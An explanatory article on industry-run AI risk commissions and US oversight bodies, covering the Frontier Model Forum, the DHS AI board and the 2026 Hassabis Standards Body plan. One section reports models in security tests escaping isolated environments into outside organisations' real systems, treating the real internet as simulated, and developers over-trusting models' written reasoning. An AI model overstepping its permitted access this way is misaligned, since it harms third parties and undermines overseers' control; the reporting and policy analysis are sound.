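# Industry-run AI commissions that report on risks and advise government

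## What an industry-run AI commission is meant to do

An industry-run AI commission reports on the risks of advanced AI and recommends measures to government. AI developers create, staff or mainly fund it. It focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the companies that develop them. These companies, known as frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a handful of others. Looser bodies of this kind have existed since 2023. The idea gained prominence in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body for frontier AI modelled on the securities industry's self-regulator.

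### Finding risks, proposing measures, advising lawmakers

A commission would find risks mostly by collecting what labs know about their own models and outsiders do not: how the models score on tests for dangerous abilities, what went wrong during testing, and which tricks get past the safeguards. It would then look for what the records from several labs have in common. It would also have to decide what counts as a risk, which is a less technical choice than it sounds. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that a body would lose public trust if it tested only for the dangers that worry labs and security agencies and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

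Proposing protective measures means turning a finding into something a lab can do or a law can require. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish between principles, such as a requirement that AI systems be safe and secure, and rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles last longer but leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. Schuett and colleagues would start with principles, under close outside supervision, and move towards rules as knowledge improves. Outside supervision is important for an industry body because principles that it both writes and interprets commit its members to very little.

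A commission gets its influence from advising lawmakers. Legislators and their staff rarely have the means to test a frontier model, so they depend on others to tell them what it can do. A commission can provide that information and draft measures to address the risks it reports.

Even if it did all of this well, a purely advisory commission could not make labs comply with standards. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argues that regulating frontier AI requires a process for setting standards, a system of registration and reporting that lets regulators see what labs are doing, and a way to make labs comply. An advisory body can help with the standards and pass on whatever its members choose to report.

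### From publishing a report to barring a product

Commissions can vary widely in how much power they have over AI labs. The weakest only publish reports, which labs can ignore. A commission that writes standards has somewhat more power, because customers, insurers and courts can judge a lab's conduct against a written standard even where no law requires the lab to follow it.

The commission needs access to models to test them, and it needs that access early for pre-release review, in which an outside body tests a model before the developer releases it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, labs now grant such access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Guaranteed early access to every lab's models would make the commission a prime target for foreign spies.

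Instead of testing models itself, a commission can also certify third-party auditors, outside organisations that check a developer's models or practices against a standard. Its power then comes from deciding whose audits count. An auditor's certificate can easily become outdated, because the model can change after the audit.

The strongest power is to bar a product from the market, and a private body generally needs the backing of a statute or a public agency to do that. Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar range, from voluntary certification, to an authority that can punish non-compliance, to licences for deploying or even developing a model. A body's powers can also change over time. Under the Hassabis plan, labs would submit models voluntarily at first, and review would later become a condition of deployment in the United States.

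### How it differs from other bodies

Several kinds of organisation do work that looks similar, but they differ in who funds them, who can dismiss their leaders and what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate.

| Body | Who sets it up and pays | Whom it answers to | What it can do to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-run commission | AI developers, wholly or mainly | Its board, and often the companies behind it | Publish the refusal or expel the member |
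| Government commission | A legislature or head of government, with public money | Whoever appointed it | Usually little beyond reporting, though some can compel testimony |
| Trade association | Its member companies | Its members | Expel the member |
| Regulator | A legislature, with public money or compulsory fees | The legislature, the government and the courts | Fine it, issue orders or withdraw a licence, as the law allows |
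| Self-regulatory organisation | An industry, often under a statute | Its board and usually a public agency | Fine, suspend or expel the member |

Self-regulation means companies setting and policing rules for their own industry. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that does this formally, often under a public agency. The American model in most AI proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the brokerage industry and oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. That supervision is a form of federal oversight, meaning a US agency's legal power to approve, change or reverse what an SRO does. An industry-run commission may become an SRO, but it need not have an agency supervising it.

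It is harder to keep a commission distinct from a trade association, because both take the industry's money and talk to lawmakers. A trade association openly exists to advance its members' interests, whereas a commission claims to report risks whether or not the report suits its members. The way to tell them apart is to see how each handles a finding that would cost its members money.

### The case for industry expertise

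The labs have the models, the records of how those models behave, the computing power to run large tests and most of the people who know how to design those tests. Schuett and colleagues base their recommendations on the assumption that developers are best placed to innovate on safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The Council on Foreign Relations piece says that people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way are scarce and have increasingly gone to private companies. A public body starting from scratch would have to outbid the labs to hire them.

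The other argument for an industry-run commission is speed. Labs release new models every few months, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. A committee of engineers from several labs could agree on a new precaution in weeks. This is a better argument against legislation than against government in general, because an executive branch can also move quickly when its measures are voluntary. The White House designed a voluntary testing framework in about two months in the summer of 2026.

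### The basic objection, and regulatory capture

The people who would report an AI system's risks also profit from it. A lab that tells lawmakers its next model is dangerous invites delays, costs and perhaps a ban, while competitors that keep quiet gain. This conflict of interest can distort a report even if nobody lies, because staff may study the convenient questions first, choose the milder reading of an ambiguous result, or recommend the precautions their company already takes.

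People inside the industry have accepted much of this. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed in a personal capacity to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which calls self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to protect the public sufficiently without government intervention. Schuett and colleagues note that developers know most about safety but have incentives that do not match the public interest. They therefore propose that developers work out the practices and regulators judge whether those practices are adequate. This seems right, because industry expertise is a good reason to have labs supply the evidence but a much weaker reason to let them decide what is adequate.

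Having AI labs fund their own evaluators carries a risk already seen in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece treats this as the closest analogy. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes a related objection that the accord the White House reached with AI companies in 2026 leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

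Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The overseer's staff hear from the companies every day but rarely from the public. They rely on the companies for facts, sometimes for their budget, and often for their next job. After some years, usually without any bribery, they see most questions as the companies do. FINRA's rules guard against this by requiring public governors to outnumber industry representatives on the board. Critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention shifts accordingly.

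Because the industry builds an industry-run commission itself, the word "capture" better describes the danger to the government that takes the commission's advice. If lawmakers have no other source of facts, the industry can capture them through the commission. Proposed remedies mostly concern funding, board seats and guaranteed access. One example is paying for safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry.

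### What there would have been to collect in the summer of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began checking its own security tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which models taking part in simulated hacking exercises had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the test environment.

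The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, after searching 141,006 test runs, and told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it told the public on 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of those organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic did not name any government agency among those it had notified.

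On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model in one of the institute's own tests, this time with internet access that the testers had granted on purpose. Nolan (2026) noted that week in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Meta had become the third major lab to disclose a breach of this kind. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Its staff had found the records in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

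Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models behave as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning.

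### What the government already had

The US government had an office for testing frontier models, but not one for receiving reports like these. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The office announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that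 testers can see what the model itself can do.

A public body that is independent of AI companies is not necessarily independent of politicians, and CAISI's position was weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that no statute sets out its responsibilities. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Its director left after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By November it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center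 for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The other instrument was the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Press accounts sometimes describe this as 30 days before public release, which usually comes later. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

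Officials completed the framework by early August and kept it private. Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who said the framework excludes open models and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

Neither CAISI's agreements, as NIST described them, nor the order required companies to report accidents during their own testing. A commission could have set up a common reporting channel and a deadline. This would have had little effect before July, because companies can't report incidents that nobody has noticed, and the January case went unnoticed for about seven months. A duty to search the records would have done more. Anthropic searched its records because a rival had published.

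A shared standard for running dangerous tests would probably have been the larger gain. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists practices the company now asks of outside testers: no internet access by default, a check of the environment before every evaluation, explicit limits in the instructions, and live monitoring that can end a run. These practices apply only to organisations that test Anthropic's models. The best argument for a commission's speed is that it could have proposed the same list to every lab within weeks.

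A commission could also have provided a second opinion on the cause. Anthropic's first explanation was more favorable to its models than its second, and the only checks on either were the company's own further work and an investigation by METR on terms the company had agreed to. But Anthropic made the correction itself, by re-running the models from chosen points in the incidents and analyzing their internal activity. Outsiders can do neither unless the lab gives them access.

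The government has since taken on part of this role. In October, a federal task force told labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December, labs agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

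## Industry-led AI bodies from 2023 to 2025

Companies had already tried parts of a commission's job before the incidents of 2026. The US Chamber of Commerce published the report of its AI commission in March 2023, four leading labs founded the Frontier Model Forum that July, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) put several AI chief executives on an advisory board in April 2024. The DHS board was a government body, not an industry-run commission, but it gave the labs a formal channel to the government, which such a commission would want. None of these bodies could order a company to do anything, so their influence depended on what they published and who acted on it.

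### The Chamber of Commerce's AI Commission

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby in the United States, launched its AI commission in January 2022. Its president, Suzanne Clark, said at the time that the country needed "reasonable and responsible rules" for AI. Two former members of Congress chaired the commission: John Delaney, a Democrat from Maryland, and Mike Ferguson, a Republican from New Jersey. The Chamber's report, *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023), lists ten other commissioners: five from companies (Salesforce, LiveRamp, Bank of America, IBM and LinkedIn), three from think tanks and two from universities. No frontier lab had a seat, although Microsoft owns LinkedIn. Most of the business members came from companies that use AI or sell it to other businesses, and the report mostly addresses those companies'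 concerns.

Like a congressional committee, the commission held hearings, in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and met more than 87 witnesses over a year. It also asked the public for written answers on how to define AI, how to balance fairness with innovation, and how AI would affect the workforce. Some witnesses came from outside business. Doug Bloch, a Teamsters union official, said in Palo Alto that he worried less about robots taking his members' jobs than about algorithms supervising them, and he wanted collective bargaining and regulation to deal with it. But the Chamber's technology arm also sent written answers to the Chamber's own commission, and the report's discussion of bias relies heavily on them.

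The report came out on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Its summary lists threats to privacy and personal liberty, bias, lost jobs, and the security consequences of losing the AI race to China. The summary does not mention developers losing control of their models. The commission warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy", a striking statement for a business lobby to publish. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* led with the commission's call for rules.

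The commission wanted light regulation. Agencies would apply existing law first, and Congress would fill the gaps. New laws would address particular uses of AI, whatever the underlying technology, and voluntary standards would be enough for low-risk uses. Several witnesses wanted a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they go on sale. The commission noted that the FDA's delays can hold back lifesaving treatments, and it preferred to leave each existing agency in charge of its own field. It also wanted more money for agencies to hire technical staff, more visas for skilled workers and clearer patent rules.

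Its most demanding recommendation was compulsory impact assessments. A company using AI in areas such as housing, hiring or health care would have to assess how the system affected people, and the result would determine whether the use counted as high risk. High-risk uses would face legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before launch.

The company would carry out the assessment itself. The commission declined to recommend the compulsory independent audits that some people had argued for. It said AI auditing had no agreed technical standards and no professional bodies to train or govern auditors, so a company could choose an auditor with favourable methods. This was a fair description of the market in 2023, but a company that assesses itself is even freer to choose a favourable method. The commission's only check was a suggestion that companies might have to disclose their assessments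 to an agency or another independent body. It could also have proposed an organisation to write the missing standards and train the auditors, which is roughly what later plans for an industry body do.

The commission recommended some measures that Chamber members had reason to dislike. Compulsory impact assessments would have cost many of them money, as would the report's call for companies to notify people when an automated system affects them. The Chamber distanced itself somewhat from these recommendations. A line on the cover presents the report as the view of the commission only. The press release from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) left impact assessments out of its list of recommendations. It also repeated the Chamber's complaint that a White House blueprint for AI policy would hamper American competitiveness, although the commission had relied on a version of that blueprint for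 its advice on notifying people. These differences did not lead to an open dispute. The R Street Institute, where commissioner Adam Thierer worked, welcomed the report in *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*.

Congress received the report but did not turn it into law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce submitted it for the record of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI rules in May 2023, where one of the commissioners, IBM's Christina Montgomery, testified alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman. The Chamber submitted it again in December, to a House committee. The main federal measure that year was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October. It imposed reporting duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, an important departure from the commission's advice that rules should depend on how people use AI.

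### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a nonprofit funded by its member companies, which build frontier models. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, had served on the Chamber's commission while at the Brookings Institution. That commission ended after one report, but the Forum is permanent. Of the bodies that existed before 2026, the Forum comes closest to an industry-run commission.

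The Frontier Model Forum develops good practice for the industry, advances research on AI safety, and helps companies share information about risks. Its publications include short issue briefs and a series of technical reports, begun in April 2025, on labs' safety frameworks, in which each lab sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Forum also announces grants from the AI Safety Fund, which its founding companies and several philanthropic donors started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The Forum made the first grants in April 2024 and announced a new group of recipients in December 2025.

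These publications discuss general methods. The Forum does not grade its members' models or name labs that have fallen short, and no member is known to have disliked anything it has published. It has little reason to publish a critical report, since the companies the report would hurt also pay the staff who would write it.

Information sharing is the task closest to what a risk commission would do. All the member companies signed an agreement on it in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The examples in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* include help with chemical, biological,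 radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to act on its own.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary, so a lab that keeps a discovery to itself breaks no rule. The founders gave the Forum this task at its launch, but the members signed the agreement only 20 months later, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining what they could share. The delay weakens the argument that an industry body can act within weeks, because rival companies must consider trade secrets and competition law before they exchange anything.

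The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of safeguard-breaking prompts and improved safety procedures, and had used them to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the shared material to develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to try sharing with frontier AI companies outside its membership, and to open further channels to governments where needed. The update gives no figures and no example of a flaw that one lab fixed because another had warned it. Secrecy is reasonable here, because publishing a working attack would help attackers, but it means lawmakers have to take the Forum's word for how well the system works.

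The best-documented use of the Forum in 2026 served its members' commercial interests as well as security. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from American models to improve their own. Every lab loses money when a competitor copies its model, so each has a reason to warn the others. A lab has less incentive to tell the others about an embarrassing accident of its own.

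In May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that policymakers should not confuse information sharing with incident reporting. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a government workshop two days later, describes sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets set criteria. The Forum said a developer may also brief an agency informally about a new capability, on terms both sides accept.

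The distinction between informal sharing and official reporting is useful because engineers will speak less freely if anything they tell a competitor might count as an official report, and an agency cannot do much with a stream of informal tips. It also suits the members, because it keeps their channel voluntary and leaves compulsory reporting to a government system that did not yet exist for accidents during testing. The timing of Anthropic's search of its own tests that July suggests that the company was responding to OpenAI's public announcement, not to a private warning through the Forum.

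The Forum testified on AI security before a House Homeland Security subcommittee on 4 June 2026, but no federal law has resulted from its advice. The federal task force's October instruction to report incidents was most likely a response to the summer's break-ins rather than to the Forum's advice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the Forum's four founders, have planned a separate organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which suggests that they do not think the Forum is enough.

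### The Homeland Security board

Biden's executive order of October 2023 also told DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, airports and internet service. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) limits the board to giving the Secretary of Homeland Security information, advice and recommendations. The Secretary at the time, Alejandro Mayorkas, chaired the board without a vote, appointed its members and could dismiss them at will.

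The board's members sat as representatives of outside interests, not as special government employees, who must follow federal conflict-of-interest law. Mayorkas also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and make their records available. DHS cited the sensitivity of the subject as the reason for the exemption. As a result, chief executives could advise the government in private on products their own companies sold.

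The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) announced the 22 members of its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. Goldman's *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (2024) identified nine who ran technology companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, AMD, IBM and Adobe. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) reported that the board also included infrastructure executives, civil rights leaders, academics and policymakers.

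Critics immediately attacked the board's membership. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru objected to the industry having seats at all: "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". Others objected to the choice of companies. Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Hugging Face and Databricks had no seats, so the board had no major developer of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Meta had been "snubbed". In an op-ed, the venture capital firm a16z complained that none of the 22 members represented a startup, and argued that large companies were using safety as a pretext to burden smaller competitors with rules.

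a16z invests in startups and had an obvious interest in the question. Even so, its complaint identifies a real problem with any such board. A company with a seat can favour precautions that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford. Mayorkas had an innocent explanation for at least one absence. According to McKay, in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*, he chose the members personally and deliberately left out social media companies. He also said he was not worried about the technology executives, because they understood that the board's mission was not "about business development".

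The board's main product was a framework for AI in critical infrastructure, which DHS published on 14 November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. According to Intelligence Community News' *DHS releases secure AI for critical infrastructure framework*, it recommends that cloud providers watch for suspicious activity and that operators tell developers how the models perform in practice. It also recommends that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure. The framework was entirely voluntary, but in calling for independent assessments the board went further than the Chamber's commission,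 which had declined to recommend compulsory outside audits.

There is no sign that the AI companies disliked anything in the document. Mayorkas said that industry had been "intensely engaged" in the drafting and that all of the board's members, by then 23, supported the result, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Unanimity among lab executives and civil rights leaders could mean that the board found real common ground or that members dropped whatever anyone strongly opposed. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the board met in private. The request for independent assessments was a small burden for the leading labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the government three months earlier.

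On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which Mayorkas had hoped would survive the change of administration. Trump revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Reuters reported that the acting DHS secretary, Benjamine Huffman, attributed the dismissals to a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". In a letter on 29 January, a member of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called them "brash and shortsighted" and pointed out that the law required many of the committees to exist.

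The AI board had no such protection. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished it and seven other bodies, effective 7 March, under an order to reduce the federal bureaucracy. The notice does not criticise the board's work. The board had existed for less than eleven months, and its members had lost their seats about two months after the framework came out. The framework had suggested that laws clarify how companies report incidents, but Congress passed no such law before the board closed. An election can end a board that depends on one official's approval, however good its advice is. An industry-run commission would at least avoid that danger, because its members could keep it going under any government.

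### The commission that Congress did not create

In June 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed a bipartisan commission on AI. U.S. Congress' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) provided for 20 commissioners, ten chosen by each party, and did not allow people from industry or any other single background to form a majority. The Chamber, however, had picked its own commissioners, the Forum belongs to the labs, and Mayorkas had selected the DHS board himself. The commission would have had six months to deliver an interim report with proposals for urgent action, and six more to recommend "a comprehensive, binding regulatory framework". It would have published a follow-up report within another year and then closed. Federal agencies would have had to give it information on request, but it would have had no power to subpoena AI companies. If a lab refused to hand over documents,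 the commission could only have notified Congress and the investigative authorities. It would have been far more independent than the Forum, but with less access to what the labs knew. The bill went to the House science committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, about two weeks before the members of the DHS board lost their seats.

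## The Hassabis plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body with more power than any of these. Its reviews would be voluntary at first, but it could later keep a model off the American market. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says he expects artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, within a few years. He argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is making the technology advance faster than anyone's understanding of it.

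The idea had been around for a few months. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls suggesting in April that AI have a federally supervised self-regulator. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an industry-funded "frontier AI regulatory organization".

The government's handling of two new releases made the question urgent. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to disable its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no set procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

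### What Hassabis proposed

The United States would set up the Standards Body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, much like FINRA. Hassabis does not say which agency would oversee it. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the body would need a lot of money to hire people the labs also want and to run large-scale tests. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than Congress allows for civil servants.

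The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. In the interview with Axios, Hassabis said that independent members would hold a majority. He pictured winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, sitting alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. His essay doesn't mention the majority, which is odd because without it the companies that pay for the body could also outvote everyone else on it.

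The body would decide which models to review by choosing benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and setting threshold scores. A model that reached them would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds would be exempt, so the rules would not affect most startups and universities. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country.

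Google had suggested starting with a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, with a placeholder threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. A lab can estimate a model's training computation before training begins, whereas benchmarks require an existing model. But computation is a poor guide to danger, and Google also wanted to replace it with a test of capability as soon as possible.

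Hassabis would update the benchmarks regularly to keep pace with the technology. If the threshold rises with the best models, a model that counts as frontier this year could no longer be covered next year, even though it is just as dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models might have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. Google's eventual standard would avoid this problem because it depends on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, regardless of how it compares with other models.

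The safety tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields. Some would look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. The body would also check that labs watermark AI-generated images and that humans can read a model's written reasoning. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with the labs. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that labs could not train their models to pass them. It would update the tests "perhaps quarterly to start" and drop those that had become too easy.

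The body would also encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. Hassabis expects the prestige of the label to attract companies. That might persuade a newcomer, but OpenAI and Anthropic hardly need the label to show that they are at the frontier.

The body's largest power under the plan would be to coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs" if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis gives this power only half a sentence and does not say who would decide on a slowdown, how long it would last or what would happen to a lab that carried on. The rest of the plan mostly concerns the release of finished models. A slowdown would require someone to check what labs were training internally, and the essay describes no way to do that.

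### One model's path through the review

Suppose a lab has trained a model that scores above the thresholds and plans to release it on 1 October. That score makes the lab a Frontier Lab if it was not one already. During the voluntary phase, the lab might hand the model over on 1 September. It could also wait until 25 September, because Hassabis asks for review "up to 30 days before release", which sets a maximum but no minimum. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

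The body's staff run their tests, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs on those that bear on national security. Suppose they find that a persistent user can get past the safeguards and obtain real help with a biological weapon. The lab can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or go ahead on 1 October anyway. The body has no power to stop the release. Publishing the finding would put pressure on the lab, but Hassabis does not say whether the body could publish it. If someone finds a critical flaw after the release, the lab is supposed to work with the body to fix it.

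In the mandatory phase, the lab could not deploy the same model in the United States until it passed. The lab would presumably fix the safeguards and resubmit it. Hassabis sets no deadline for the body's decision and gives the lab no way to appeal. Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for an AI self-regulator. He would let a lab appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A long appeal could hurt a lab more than fixing the safeguards would, because its rivals release new models every few months.

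A lab whose model failed the review could still run it internally or release it in another country. Kahn points out that the requirement would also not cover models built for military or government use, which never need access to the American market. If a lab published a failed model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on a foreign website, Americans could download them. Thomas would deal with this mainly through businesses, by barring cloud providers from offering uncertified foreign models and keeping a register of approved open models. He admits that a determined individual would get around the rules. He would also test models that labs use only internally.

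The lab's next model, six months later, would probably face different tests. Changing the tests makes it harder to train a model to pass them, which is why they are updated. But a lab could also spend months and a great deal of money training a model without knowing what standard it would have to meet.

### Praise from rivals, and Bengio's objection

The proposal won praise from people who rarely agree. According to Kahn, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would control powerful AI, called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation,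 said the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Most of this was not binding. Altman and Musk praised the proposal without promising to submit a model. But after the events of June, the labs had a practical reason to want such a body, because a known test with a known timetable would be easier to plan around than a sudden order. Anthropic and OpenAI had both objected to the government's interventions as excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal.

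Other reactions were hostile. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the plan a "self-serving roadmap for an industry bent on racing to the AI horizon". Axios reported fears that certification would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get certified. The Council on Foreign Relations published its warnings about independence nine days after the essay.

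The most useful objection came from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who directs research at the safety organisation LawZero. He said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review, but "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" for making it mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis writes that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests are "shown to be effective and robust", but he gives no date and doesn't say who would judge the tests.

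Sacks had worried about the transition that Bengio wanted. In May the White House was preparing an order on voluntary model testing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Sacks told President Trump a later administration might easily make the tests mandatory. Hassabis openly proposed this transition but gave no date. Leaving the date open probably helped the plan win support from both sides, and a firm deadline might well have lost Sacks's support.

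Even so, Bengio has the better argument. A lab that wants to delay mandatory review can always say the tests are not ready, and it will often be right if the tests change every quarter. One solution would be to set a date when review becomes mandatory unless the supervising agency postpones it and publishes its reasons. The labs would then have a reason to help get the tests ready.

### Amodei's agency and OpenAI's stronger CAISI

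Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked for something tougher in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June. He writes that Anthropic supported transparency laws while the risks were uncertain, and argues that the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, because aircraft, like frontier AI, are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed.

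Under his plan, models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. These safeguards matter to Anthropic because of the order it faced that month.

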